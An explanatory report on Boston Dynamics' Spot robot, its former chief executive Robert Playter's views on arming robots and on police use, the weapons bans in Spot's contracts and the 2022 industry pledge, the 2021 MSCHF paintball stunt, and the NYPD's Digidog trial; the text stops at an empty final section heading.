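# Robert Playter and Boston Dynamics on police and military use of the Spot robot

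## Who is Robert Playter, and what has he said about armed robots and police?

Robert Playter is an engineer who ran Boston Dynamics, a robot maker in Waltham, Massachusetts, from 2019 until February 2026. Under him, the company turned from research to selling products, starting with Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a German Shepherd. Most Spots inspect factories, power plants and building sites. About 60 US police departments also use them, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025). Playter publicly defended selling Spot to police while campaigning for laws against mounting weapons on robots like it.

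### Spot and its military ancestry

Spot weighs about 70 pounds and walks on electrically driven legs. An operator steers it by remote control. In CBS News' *Boston Dynamics*, a *60 Minutes* report from March 2021, Playter explained that the robot handles foot placement, gait and balance, so the operator only has to give it a direction. Spot can also leave its charging station and walk a preprogrammed route alone. Five 3D cameras map its surroundings and help it avoid obstacles. At the time of the report, Spot cost about $75,000 before accessories, and it could open a door only if a person told it where the hinges were.

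What a Spot can do depends mostly on the equipment the customer mounts on it. Factories add thermal cameras and acoustic sensors. For police, *Boston Dynamics Spot for Public Safety*, a product description on the trade site Officer.com, lists two-way communication for hostage and active-shooter incidents, and sensors for toxic gas and radioactive material. Customers can also add an arm, and some find uses the company never planned. In *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world with its state-of-the-art robots*, an interview in the consulting firm PwC's magazine strategy+business, Playter described how the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation got its Spot to disconnect high-voltage equipment without help from Boston Dynamics. Customers' freedom to add their own equipment and find their own uses also makes it easy to mount a gun on a Spot.

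Spot descends from military research. Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 while working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and contracts from the US military and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for its early work. HRI Podcast's *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (2022) reports that Playter credits this money with letting the company create its fundamental technology. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, Playter said the company mainly wrote simulation software for its first ten years or so. Then, in about 2003, it won a DARPA contract to build a robot dog in roughly a year. The robot, BigDog, ran on a go-kart engine without a muffler and was, in Playter's words, "horribly loud". After about five years of work it could cross rocks and slippery mud. More DARPA robots followed, including Cheetah, built to find out how fast a legged machine can run, and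 LS3, an 800-pound pack mule that could carry 400 pounds. None of them got past the prototype stage.

By about 2012, Playter recalled, Boston Dynamics expected government money for robotics to run out, and it looked for a buyer who would keep investing. Google bought it in 2013. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, kept asking what the product would be and wanted something for the home. Playter and his colleagues thought that was premature, since a household, unlike a factory, could not justify spending $100,000 on a robot. They did agree that a product would have to be smaller than BigDog and probably electric, which led to Spot. SoftBank bought the company in 2017, and Hyundai took a majority stake in 2021. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot to selected customers in 2019 and opened general sales in the United States in 2020, at $74,500 according to VentureBeat (2020). By April 2023, customers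 had about a thousand Spots.

### Career and departure

Playter took his doctorate at MIT, where his work included programming the first robot somersault, and joined Boston Dynamics in 1994. He was chief operating officer before he succeeded Raibert as chief executive, a promotion that sources date to 2019 or 2020. His farewell email, reprinted in full by Wessling (2026) in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, gives "the fall of 2019". The sources probably disagree because the company didn't announce the change until some months later. He announced his resignation on 10 February 2026 and left on 27 February. The company said he was retiring, but former employees told Jones (2026), in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, that the board had pushed executives out because it was unhappy that competitors were catching up. A spokesperson described the changes as preparation for mass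 production. Neither account connects his exit with weapons or police. Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, ran the company in the interim. Rohit Prasad, formerly a senior AI executive at Amazon, took over on 7 October 2026, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*. Boston Dynamics' statements about its federal customers later in 2026 were therefore made after Playter had left.

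### Public statements, 2020 to 2026

In September 2020, a year into the job, Playter described Spot to VentureBeat as a platform that makes whatever it carries more valuable. He wanted outsiders to experiment with it, because "there's things we haven't thought of yet". Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* the following March about viewers who find the company's videos terrifying. "The rogue robot story is a powerful story," Playter answered. "But it's fiction. Robots don't have agency."

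In October 2022, after videos had spread online of owners strapping guns to commercial robots, Boston Dynamics and five other makers published a pledge not to weaponize their general-purpose robots (robots sold for many kinds of work, not designed for combat). In an emailed comment published on 6 October in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), Playter said the company was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm such machines. He wrote that the public had to be able to trust the technology before it would accept it, "and that means we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it."

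Fridman asked him about the pledge on 28 April 2023. Playter said that Boston Dynamics had written the letter and then found the co-signers. He called a robot this mobile "justifiably a scary thing" because it could easily be set up to let a remote operator hurt someone, and said the company had wanted to "draw a bright line". He added that he employed a policy director to take the matter to lawmakers and regulators.

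The strategy+business interview is undated but evidently also from 2023, since Playter discusses ChatGPT and more than a thousand Spots in the field. In it he says, "The industry that we're hoping to build only exists if people trust robots." He also spoke to the podcast POLITICO Tech about robots and the public backlash against police use of Spot. In an undated notice about the episode, Boston Dynamics paraphrases him as saying that ideas of robots taking over the world are fantasies fueled by fear. The notice doesn't include any response from him to critics of police use.

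Playter gave his fullest account in *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023. He asked Congress to prohibit the weaponization of general-purpose robots and urged federal agencies to publish guidance for police departments that use them. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) dates his return to *60 Minutes* to 4 January 2026. Asked whether people should fear runaway robots, he said "Absolutely not", according to eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor*, and added that anyone who saw how hard his engineers worked to get simple tasks done would stop worrying.

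### Why he opposes arming robots

Playter's argument is commercial and rests on trust. Mobile robots will spread into workplaces, streets and homes only if people accept them, and people will refuse if they expect to get hurt. A few viral videos of armed robots are enough to make people fear all robots, even harmless ones. A robot maker therefore has good reason to forbid its customers from arming its robots, and to want a law that stops everyone else from arming theirs.

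Playter gave some support for his claim that armed robots frighten the public. He told the senators that the videos had caused "widespread fear and condemnation" in the press, government and universities and online. He cited no survey or lost sale to support his further claim that this fear would leave the industry smaller. His own customer list makes that claim less obvious, because a utility can buy a Spot to read its gauges whether or not the public likes robots. The argument is more convincing for robots in streets and homes, where he expected the industry to go. He also objected on moral grounds that weapons on such robots raise "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues", but this repeats the pledge almost word for word and he did not develop it.

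Playter gave even less argument for exempting the military. He wanted a ban "in civilian society", and told the senators that the state bills his company was helping to develop "appropriately" exempted military systems and contractors, as well as bomb squads that use robots to disable explosives. The exemption for bomb squads needs no defense, since their purpose is to prevent harm. For the military, he offered no reason beyond the word "appropriately". He could have argued that the public may see army robots and factory robots as separate, so arming one would not hurt its view of the other. He did not say this, and the argument would be awkward coming from a company whose factory robot grew out of DARPA contracts.

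One passage suggests that Playter was not much troubled by soldiers using armed robots. In a section on foreign competition, he mentions seeing, "with some surprise", a video of US Marines testing a robot dog that carried a rocket launcher. He complains that the dog was Chinese-made and might not be secure, and he raises no objection to the launcher.

### Why he thinks fear of robots is misplaced

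Playter argues that the fear of robots comes partly from fiction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he traced it to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots taking over. He thinks a century of similar entertainment has taught people to expect that ending. He also thinks the way robots move adds to the fear. Until recently only animals walked like animals, so viewers credit a walking machine with an intelligence it lacks. His example for the senators was Atlas, the company's humanoid robot, which could do a backflip but, he estimated, would not tie shoelaces "for years or maybe decades".

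He also has reasons that do not depend on psychology. An onlooker can see whether a robot is doing its job, whereas a chatbot's false answer may look true. Robots also have to be built reliably and affordably, so they cannot spread as quickly as software. He thought this "probably buys us many years".

These are decent reasons not to fear a robot that turns on people on its own. They don't address the fear of a robot fully controlled by someone with bad intentions, which Playter himself called justifiably scary. His position is consistent if he meant that people should worry about the operator rather than the machine. It also reflects when he took it. In 2021 he said "Robots don't have agency", but by the end of 2023 he was predicting "unprecedented levels of autonomy" and giving that as a reason to legislate.

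### Why he supports sales to police

The case for police use is that a robot can approach an armed man behind a barricade, or a suspicious package, so that no officer has to. It can also bring a communications link, food or water to someone during negotiations over surrender. Spot can climb stairs and open doors, which Playter believes makes it better at keeping people safe than older police robots on wheels. He stressed that public safety customers were "only a small percentage" of the total.

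His evidence is one incident in Florida. Officers used a Spot to see into a car where a hostage-taker was holding a three-year-old, and they got the child out unharmed. The statement links to a case study on the website of a company, Flymotion, not to a police report. If the account is right, it is a good example of what a remote camera can do. It is weaker evidence for Spot over its wheeled rivals, since looking into a car does not obviously require legs. It is also little evidence of how often such rescues happen or what else a department does with the robot.

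Most of what Playter says about opponents of police robots is assertion. He suggested that the controversy arose "perhaps with a view to fictitious 'RoboCop' doomsday scenarios", and that people who sensationalize it use robots to divert attention from the real issue, the relationship between police and their communities. He said this shortly after his company took part in two long, hostile Los Angeles city council hearings over a Spot that donors had offered to the police. He described the outcome as approval "with no votes to spare". A University of Michigan report (2024) gives the vote as 8–4, and eight is the smallest possible majority of the council's fifteen seats.

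The RoboCop theory doesn't account for the many critics whose concerns are not about rogue robots. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) describes civil liberties groups and technologists who warn that such machines could normalize more militarized policing, and New Yorkers who objected to the cost and to surveillance. Playter's comments about agency and shoelaces don't address these concerns. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, sees a place for robot dogs in police work but rejects the idea that the public's unease is "just a psychological quirk". He told Bloomberg News, in remarks quoted on the Tech Policy Lab's website, that overuse of robots "will further dehumanize police to the public". If Calo is right, the robot is part of the relationship between police and community, so arguing about it is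 not a diversion.

Playter made one practical concession to critics. By December 2023, Boston Dynamics required its US police customers to write a policy on how they would use the robot and to share it with their communities. He presented this as a way of "educating" people and making clear that the robot benefits everyone, so he saw the policy as at least partly a way to persuade the public.

On several related questions, only the company has commented. Boston Dynamics' blog post *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* presents the weapons ban alongside the company's support for public safety work, and a Q&A on its website rules out mass surveillance and addresses current military use. The company also issued the 2021 statement, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that condemned an art group for putting a paintball gun on a Spot. Playter's closest remark on surveillance is half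 a sentence in strategy+business, where he said robots should not "impinge upon anybody's privacy".

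## What do Spot's terms and the 2022 pledge forbid, and how can they be enforced?

Playter wanted a law against arming general-purpose robots, but Boston Dynamics' customers already accept such a ban by contract. Spot buyers agree to the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), and renters agree to its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). The current editions, 1.24 and 1.16 respectively, both date from 11 December 2025, two months before Playter resigned. Their weapons bans have no exception for police or soldiers, so they are stricter than the state bills Playter supported, which exempted the military.

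### The terms of sale

Clause 5.2, in the warranty section of Spot's terms, lists "Prohibited Uses" that void a buyer's warranty. Several are ordinary warranty exclusions, such as taking the machine apart or repairing it without permission. But clause 5.2.2 covers "intentional use of the Product to harm or intimidate any person or animal", as well as use "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". The list also includes illegal and "ultra-hazardous" purposes.

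A buyer who arms a Spot could lose more than free repairs. In clause 8.2, the buyer promises not to use the robot for any prohibited purpose or to break the law, "and if you do, it is at your own risk". Clause 10.1 normally prevents either side from claiming indirect losses from the other, but clause 10.3 removes that protection for breaches of 8.2. Boston Dynamics could therefore try to sue a customer for business it lost after an armed Spot appeared on the news. Playter worried about this harm, but the company would have to prove the loss. Under clause 9.2, the buyer must also cover claims that injured people bring against the company, except where the company itself was at fault.

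Clause 8.4 commits the buyer to using Spot in line with the ethical principles on the company's website. In those principles, Boston Dynamics rules out working with people who want to use its robots as "autonomous targeting systems" or in ways that violate privacy and civil rights laws. These add to clause 5.2.2, which mentions neither targeting nor privacy. But the principles are mostly promises that the company "will not authorize nor partner with" such people, so reading them as duties on the customer takes some interpretation. A few, like being "motivated by curiosity", can't sensibly bind a buyer at all. Clause 8.4 also gives a web address without a date, so it is unclear which version applies if the company rewrites the page.

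Clause 8.5 applies only to US police and public safety customers. Before their first Spot arrives, they must adopt a use policy and publish its provisions. The policy "should address issues such as privacy, surveillance, civil rights, and weaponization". They must also enroll in a basic course on safety and operation. The clause does not distinguish between a city police department and a federal agency such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

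Clause 8.5 requires a department to have a policy but sets almost no standard for what the policy contains. A department could write that it will film whatever the law allows and keep the footage for as long as it likes, and it would still have addressed surveillance. The clause also doesn't require the department to show Boston Dynamics the policy, although the contract's introduction requires public safety customers to go over a communications strategy with the company.

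The penalties for ignoring clause 8.5 are also milder. Failing to publish a policy is not a prohibited use, and it does not expose the department to claims for indirect losses. Boston Dynamics has the most leverage before delivery, when it can withhold the robot until the department publishes its policy. After delivery, clause 4.5 lets the company refuse further shipments to a customer who has defaulted, but this affects only departments that want another Spot.

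Clause 11.1 contains the company's strongest sanction against misuse. Buyers own the hardware but only license the software, which Spot needs to balance. If a buyer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate, or as a weapon, the license ends "automatically and immediately", and Boston Dynamics "may disable some or all Product functionality". Unlike ending the license, disabling the robot requires a decision by the company. Gizmodo Australia reported in 2021 that the company could do this remotely. The public summary of the terms in Boston Dynamics' *FAQ* omits this sanction and lists only the loss of the warranty, updates, repairs and replacement.

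### The terms of lease

Boston Dynamics has more control over a rented Spot because it still owns every part of the robot. The weapons ban in clause 8.2 of the lease uses nearly the same words as the terms of sale, but it also requires the customer to "ensure that the Product is not used" in the forbidden ways, whereas buyers promise only not to misuse the robot themselves. A police department that lent its rented Spot to someone who armed it would therefore break the lease, even if no officer handled the weapon.

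Police customers who rent Spot have the same duties as buyers (clause 7.10). But clause 7.9 also lets Boston Dynamics inspect a rented robot during business hours with ten days' written notice. The buyer's promises in section 8 of the terms of sale include no such right. A customer could easily remove a gun within ten days, so inspection would be better at catching permanent alterations than weapons.

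The lease also lets Boston Dynamics act before a violation occurs. Under clause 10.8, a customer is in default once the company receives "credible information" that the customer intends to violate the law or any material term. The company may then cancel the lease, demand all the remaining rent, claim the robot's replacement value and repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process". The lease is unclear about notice, because section 11 begins by requiring ten days' written notice for every remedy, but its repossession clause allows the company to act "without notice to Customer".

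Boston Dynamics at first leased Spot partly so that it could enforce its terms. In WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog* (2019), Michael Perry, then the company's vice president for business development, said it wanted to be selective about customers and able to take a robot back if a customer broke the agreement. When general sales began in 2020, the company gave up the ability to take back the robots it sold.

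### A shotgun on a police Spot

Suppose a police department bolts a shotgun to its Spot so that an officer can fire it by remote control. The scenario is plausible, since police have already used a robot to kill. WBUR recounts that in 2016, Dallas police used a bomb disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a sniper who had shot five officers dead. Experts described it as the first time anyone had intentionally killed a person with a non-military robot.

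If the department bought its Spot, it breaks the contract as soon as it sends the robot out with the gun, because the robot is then enabling a weapon whether or not anyone fires. Keeping an armed Spot in storage is less clearly a breach, because clause 5.2.2 is about use. In its FAQ, Boston Dynamics paraphrases the rule as a ban on a robot "configured to hold a weapon", which would cover a stored robot, but those words are not in the clause.

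Once a police department deploys an armed Spot, the warranty is void, the software license ends, and Boston Dynamics may disable the robot. If the gun wounds a bystander who sues the company, the department will probably have to pay for the company's defense. But the department owns the hardware, so it keeps it. Publishing a policy that permits armed robots would not protect the department. Clause 8.5 requires a policy that deals with weaponization, but nothing in it allows the policy to override the ban.

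If the department rented its Spot, the company could act sooner, because a credible tip that officers were planning to fit the gun would put the department in default. The company could then cancel the lease and repossess the robot, though its staff seem unlikely to remove an armed machine from a police station without a court order.

Neither contract would help much in a case like Dallas, where officers improvised in an emergency and needed the robot to work only once. A department that believes it is about to save lives will not stop because of a warranty, and the company would hear about it only after the shooting was over. The contracts should work better against a department that wants to keep an armed robot in service for years, because the robot will need repairs, updates and a valid license.

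Boston Dynamics must also learn of a violation before it can act. Clause 12 of the terms of sale allows it to use data from the robot to answer support requests and improve its products, but doesn't list checking whether customers obey the rules as a purpose. The company would more likely learn that a customer had mounted a shotgun on a robot from a news report, or from unexplained holes in a robot sent in for repair. It would then have to be willing to act against a paying customer, and switching off a robot during a standoff could put people in danger. Residents who object have little say, since ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

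Screening customers before a sale does not solve the problem. The company checks every purchase request against the US government's lists of denied persons and entities, which won't include any American police department. In Smithsonian magazine's *Businesses Can Now Buy Spot, Boston Dynamics’ Robotic ‘Dog’*, Perry admits that beyond such checks "there's not a lot that we can do ahead of time". In its later blog post on the pledge, Boston Dynamics says it works closely with prospective customers to understand their plans. This may well identify a buyer who is open about wanting a weapon, but not one whose plans change after the sale.

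### Scouting and intimidation

The ban on using Spot "to enable any weapon" is harder to apply when no gun is mounted on the robot. For example, armed officers might send Spot into a room ahead of them to find out where a suspect is hiding, and then shoot him. On a broad reading, they used the robot to enable a weapon, because its camera showed them where to aim. On a narrow reading, they did not, because the robot only supplied information and the guns would have worked without it.

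The company clearly prefers the narrow reading. Its FAQ lists assessing "hostile threats remotely" among ordinary police uses. Massachusetts State Police, who borrowed a Spot for three months in 2019, told WBUR that they used it as a "mobile remote observation device" to look at places where, for example, an armed suspect might be hiding. Perry said at the time that the company's main interest was collecting information where it was too dangerous to send a person. The narrow reading is sensible, because if giving an armed officer useful information counted as enabling a weapon, the contract would forbid almost all police work with Spot.

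Boston Dynamics' ethical principles describe the limit on targeting in two different ways. The company rules out "autonomous targeting systems", which would cover software that picks out a person and sends the location to a gun, but not an officer watching a screen. In the passage on government customers, however, it describes its terms as prohibiting "weaponization, targeting and violation of privacy and civil rights laws", without limiting targeting to autonomous systems. Under that wording, an operator who uses Spot's camera to direct a police sniper might also be in breach. The question would arise quite often for an army that uses Spot for reconnaissance, though perhaps seldom for police.

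A Spot that unintentionally frightens people, say by walking past a bus stop on its way to a suspicious package, does not breach the contract. A breach of clause 5.2.2 requires intentional use to intimidate, so it depends on the operator's purpose rather than bystanders' reactions. The most the contract offers bystanders is the published use policy and the communications strategy. If a department knew its patrols scared a neighborhood and continued them, the answer would be less clear, but the company would probably struggle to establish a breach without proof that the department wanted people scared.

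Perry has applied the intimidation rule quite strictly to at least one kind of customer. Digital Trends quotes him on turning down a "pretty lucrative" sale to a haunted house that wanted Spot for a jump scare, which he said "falls outside our terms of service". He gave the Associated Press a different reason, which sounds like a worry about the brand. Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions* quotes him as saying that a haunted house "frames the robot in a negative context".

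If using the robot to scare haunted house visitors, who have paid to be frightened, counts as intimidation, it is hard to see why sending it to a barricaded man's door, partly to convince him to give up, would not. Yet barricades are among the standard examples of good police use. The company could reply that police send the robot to see and talk, and that any fear is a side effect. That will often be true, but only the department knows its purpose, so it can easily comply on paper with a rule that depends on purpose. If a dispute ever did go to court, a judge in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, would decide it without a jury.

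### What the early terms contained

Customers in 2019 or 2021 may not have signed these clauses, since press reports from those years describe the terms without reproducing them. In November 2019, Perry told WBUR that the leases prohibited using the robot in a way that would "physically harm or intimidate people". When general sales began in June 2020, buyers also had to agree not to arm the robots, according to the Daily Herald, and a company spokesperson told VentureBeat that the standard terms applied to all customers, including police. By February 2021, the company's website also listed harming animals and "ultra-hazardous" purposes as prohibited uses.

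In 2020, Perry described slower sanctions to the Associated Press. He said the company could void the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the license, after which the robot would "eventually" deactivate. Smithsonian magazine quotes him saying more bluntly that harmful use would invalidate the license and the customer "wouldn't be able to use the robot". Those remarks are closer to today's clause 11.1, but they don't establish that the 2020 contract ended licenses automatically.

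None of these early accounts mentions a use policy, compulsory training or the ethical principles. The use policy was in place by December 2023, when Playter described it to the Senate forum. It resembles what critics had wanted four years earlier. After the Massachusetts trial, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts requested the state police's policy on robots and received nothing. Ryan Calo, the law professor who later spoke to Bloomberg, advised police to write a policy and then compare their actual use with it. Boston Dynamics' clause covers writing and publishing the policy, but leaves the comparison to whoever reads it.

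Kade Crockford, who directs the ACLU chapter's technology program, told WBUR that Massachusetts needed laws to set minimum protections and that a terms of service agreement "is just insufficient". The shotgun example supports this view. A law can bind the police regardless of who made their robot, and a court can apply it without waiting for the manufacturer to complain.

### The 2022 pledge

The open letter of October 2022 binds the manufacturers that signed it, whereas the contracts bind their customers. Boston Dynamics signed it with Agility Robotics and Open Robotics from the United States, ANYbotics from Switzerland, Clearpath Robotics from Canada and Unitree Robotics from China. In the letter, the companies blame "a small number of people" for "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots.

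Hobbyists were arming robots, but so were arms manufacturers, which had put guns on four-legged robots from Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells to the military. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, took almost the opposite position from Boston Dynamics. He restricted sales to the United States and its allies but would not tell those governments how to use the machines. Ghost Robotics did not sign the 2022 pledge, and the signatories did not mention the company.

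In the pledge's full text, which Axios published, the companies firmly promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others who do. They also promise, less firmly, to review customers' intended applications "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk. They ask lawmakers to prohibit misuse and other robot makers to join them. They set no deadlines and name nobody to check whether signatories comply.

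The letter is narrower than Spot's contract in some ways. The signatories warn that untrustworthy people could use robots to "invade civil rights" or to threaten and intimidate others, but they make no firm promise about such uses unless a weapon is involved. Because the pledge covers only "general-purpose" robots, a signatory could also design a separate robot for combat and sell it to an army without breaking the letter. Boston Dynamics' ethical principles don't have this gap, because in them the company promises not to weaponize "our robots".

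The 2022 pledge not to weaponize general-purpose robots has no exception for government buyers. The companies add, in a sentence that seems to have been written with governments in mind, that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defense and law enforcement. This doesn't permit arming robots for the police. The companies are only declining to criticize what governments already have, and they are vague about what that includes. Military drones and missiles surely count. A rifle-carrying robot dog that an army already has might count too, in which case the signatories were objecting to armed robots used by hobbyists but not to those used by soldiers.

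Unitree, one of the signatories, is an obvious test of whether the pledge keeps a company's robots from being armed. Around the time of the letter, The Independent reported that an exhibitor at a Russian arms fair had shown what appeared to be a modified Unitree robot dog with a grenade launcher. This does not prove that Unitree broke the pledge, because the newspaper described the robot as already on display when the pledge came out, and someone may have bought and altered it without the company's knowledge. But the newspaper also found no apparent safeguards against arming Unitree's robots. The company's terms stated only that its warranty would not cover damage from "unauthorised modification".

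The companies that signed the pledge did not promise to put a weapons ban in their contracts, so two of them could give their customers very different rules. According to The Independent, a Unitree owner who added a grenade launcher risked having to pay for his own repairs. A Spot owner who did the same today would lose the software license and might lose the use of the robot.

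## What did the paintball stunt and the New York police trial of 2021 show?

In February 2021, MSCHF, a Boston Dynamics customer and art collective in Brooklyn, mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let strangers fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics knew about the plan beforehand and did not prevent it. That same week, a Twitter user filmed the New York Police Department (NYPD) using another Spot, nicknamed Digidog, in the Bronx. Digidog was unarmed, but opposition was so strong that the department gave it up two months later.

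### Spot's Rampage

MSCHF paid $74,500 for its Spot robot, according to Inquirer Technology's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021). MSCHF mounted a .68-caliber paintball gun on the robot's back, put it in a small mock gallery at its headquarters and called the event Spot's Rampage. From 1 p.m. Eastern time on 24 February, the event's website picked a visitor at random every two minutes to steer Spot by phone and shoot at the objects in the room. Everyone else could watch the livestream.

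A reporter for the Daily Dot got an early turn at controlling the robot and found it surprisingly responsive. When the reporter tried to ram it into a stack of boxes, its obstacle detection kept it from hitting them head-on. It fell twice on a slick patch of floor and got up by itself. But Boston Dynamics had evidently built in nothing to stop a customer from mounting a gun on the robot and firing it.

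The public event went less smoothly. The game designer Steve Jackson wrote that the robot stumbled more and more and "ended up curled in a corner" (Jackson (2021), in *A Step Backward For Ogres Everywhere*). The Conversation reports that it stopped working properly. MSCHF's programmer Matthew Rayfield wrote on *Spot's Rampage*, his web page about the project, that the robot "didn't make it very long". None of these sources explains the failure. Paint on the floor may have contributed, since Spot had already slipped during the Daily Dot's test.

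### The company's response

Boston Dynamics condemned the event on Twitter on 19 or 20 February (sources differ), before MSCHF announced the project on 22 February. Its statement complained of an unnamed "art group". Vice pointed out in *Boston Dynamics: 'Provocative Art' Is Good Unless It Violates Our Terms and Conditions* that Boston Dynamics had helped to publicize the stunt.

Boston Dynamics' full statement appears in Smith (2021), *Website lets you control a robot dog armed with a paintball gun*. The company condemned any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". It accepted that provocative art could be useful, but said this art "fundamentally misrepresents Spot". It also warned that breaking the terms of sale would void the robot's warranty.

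The company did not accuse MSCHF of breaking those terms. Michael Perry said in Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* that this was "unclear" and that the company was evaluating its legal options. His doubt is understandable, because the statement described the terms as forbidding customers to harm or intimidate people or animals, and MSCHF was shooting at objects in an empty room. Press reports from 2020 also mention a ban on arming the robot, so Perry may have been unsure whether a paintball gun counted as a weapon.

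The two sides also gave different accounts of their earlier talks. MSCHF wrote on its website that Boston Dynamics "HATED this idea" and had offered "another TWO Spots for FREE" if MSCHF took the gun off. Perry told Digital Trends that MSCHF had approached the company months earlier about a creative project, and that he had suggested sending a couple of Spots to a gallery to paint with their robot arms. He said the collective called this interesting, "and then they disappeared", and that the company objected to the gun when MSCHF came back with the paintball plan. A company representative, however, told the Daily Dot that Boston Dynamics proposed the paintbrush after it heard about the gun.

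In its two accounts, the company neither mentions nor expressly denies offering free robots in return for removing the gun. Perry's story suggests how the claim might have arisen. If he proposed a painting show with two Spots as an alternative to the gun, MSCHF could have described that as a bribe of two free robots. This is a guess, but it would make both sides' accounts roughly true.

### Did Boston Dynamics switch the robot off?

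MSCHF thought Boston Dynamics might disable its Spot. Rayfield told Digital Trends that the documentation seemed to imply the company could do so, even though MSCHF had bought the robot outright. Perry replied that nobody at the company could "flip a switch", but that it could revoke the robot's license. This would stop the robot from connecting to the company's server for periodic updates, and then "the robot won't be active anymore". When Wired asked about disabling this particular Spot, he said, "We're wrestling with that," according to Smith.

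The company had good reason to hesitate. Rayfield said that a shutdown would bring "a whole second wave of press" and make people ask what Boston Dynamics did not want them to see. A shutdown is much less effective against a customer who would welcome it than against one who wants to keep a useful robot.

Perrotin, a gallery that shows MSCHF's work, says that Boston Dynamics eventually disabled the robot through an "undisclosed backdoor". MSCHF then covered the disabled robot with as many guns as it could fit and exhibited it as a memorial. If the gallery is right, the company used its strongest sanction against a group of artists. But Perrotin gives no date or evidence, and the robot had already broken down in front of an audience. The word "undisclosed" is also misleading, because Perry had described the license mechanism to a journalist before the event. Perrotin also wrongly claims that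 Boston Dynamics began a partnership with the NYPD the day after Spot's Rampage, though the police had already shown off their Spot in December. The shutdown is plausible, given what Perry said the company could do, but unconfirmed.

### The charge of a double standard

MSCHF argued that other people would arm Boston Dynamics' robots, but did not accuse the company of doing so itself. "This thing will definitely be used by police and the military to murder people," the collective wrote on its website. It thought remote control made this worse by creating "an oppressor who can pull the trigger" from somewhere else.

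Rayfield and Daniel Greenberg, MSCHF's head of strategy, blamed Boston Dynamics' popular videos for making people less wary of Spot. They argued that people who had watched it dance would think "cute dancing dog" when they met one in the street, and would feel less threatened than they should by a machine descended from military research. Greenberg also asked who could afford a $75,000 robot, implying that the answer was police forces and armies.

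Greenberg's point about price is weak, since factories and power companies can also afford Spots and buy most of them. The stunt itself was better evidence because it showed that an ordinary buyer could put a working paintball gun on a Spot within a year of the robot going on general sale, and that Boston Dynamics could do little about it even after the buyer explained the plan. It showed less about real firearms, which are heavier and recoil harder.

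Several journalists thought the company's police sales made its complaint hypocritical. Tangermann, in *Boston Dynamics Mad Someone Used Their Terrifying RoboDog as Intended*, called it "a gross double standard" to condemn MSCHF while selling robots to militarized police departments. He regarded the NYPD's use of Spot on the street as intimidation in itself. In *Boston Dynamics: Robot Cop Dog Should Not Be Used To Intimidate*, Defector questioned the rule that customers must obey the law, asking whether the company believed its robots could do harm only during illegal activity. The question is fair to ask about police customers, because the law lets officers use force and conduct searches that would be crimes for anyone else, so a promise to obey it restricts them less.

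Perry replied in Digital Trends that the same rules applied to "any customer, police, government — even folks like MSCHF", and cited the haunted house he had turned down. He added that police forces used Spot to take people out of dangerous situations, not to create them, and that MSCHF was repeating the usual story in which a robot is sentient and "here to hurt people".

This is a good answer on weapons. The company wanted no guns on artists' robots or police robots, and the NYPD did not put one on Digidog. The answer is weaker on intimidation, because Perry spoke about what police use the robot for, while Tangermann complained about how it affects people who live where police use it.

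### The Digidog trial

The NYPD leased its Spot under a contract worth about $94,000. Officers began taking it to crime scenes and hostage situations in October 2020, according to Engadget, and the department introduced it to the public in December. "This dog is going to save lives, protect people, and protect officers," Inspector Frank Digiacomo told a local television station, according to WBGO's *'Creepy' Robot Dog Loses Job With New York Police Department*.

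Most New Yorkers probably first saw the robot in late February. The Art Newspaper dates a video of it in the Bronx to 23 February, the day before Spot's Rampage. Police were responding to a home invasion with reported hostages. According to a press item on Boston Dynamics' website, the robot's camera let officers confirm, without putting anyone in the line of fire, that the suspects had fled. The video, which showed only the robot walking through the neighborhood, spread widely. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who represents part of the Bronx in Congress, called the machine a "robotic surveillance ground drone" and asked when poor communities had last seen world-class technology for schools, health care or housing.

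On 12 April, officers responding to a domestic incident took Digidog to a public housing building in Kips Bay, Manhattan. Police Magazine's *NYPD Criticized Over Use of Robot Dog* (2021) reports that the robot stayed on standby while officers arrested a suspect, whom they charged with criminal possession of a weapon. Another video spread online. Brad Hoylman, the area's state senator, said the deployment showed the "skewed priorities" of the department's leaders and would damage relations with residents, especially in public housing.

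Ben Kallos, a city councilman, and Corey Johnson, the council's speaker, then subpoenaed the department's records on the robot. In response, police officials said they had ended the contract on 22 April, although the lease had been due to run until August. A spokesperson for Mayor Bill de Blasio said he was "glad the Digidog was put down" and called it "creepy, alienating". By then officers had used the robot in the field six times, according to police figures reported by Gizmodo.

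### The objections and the police defense

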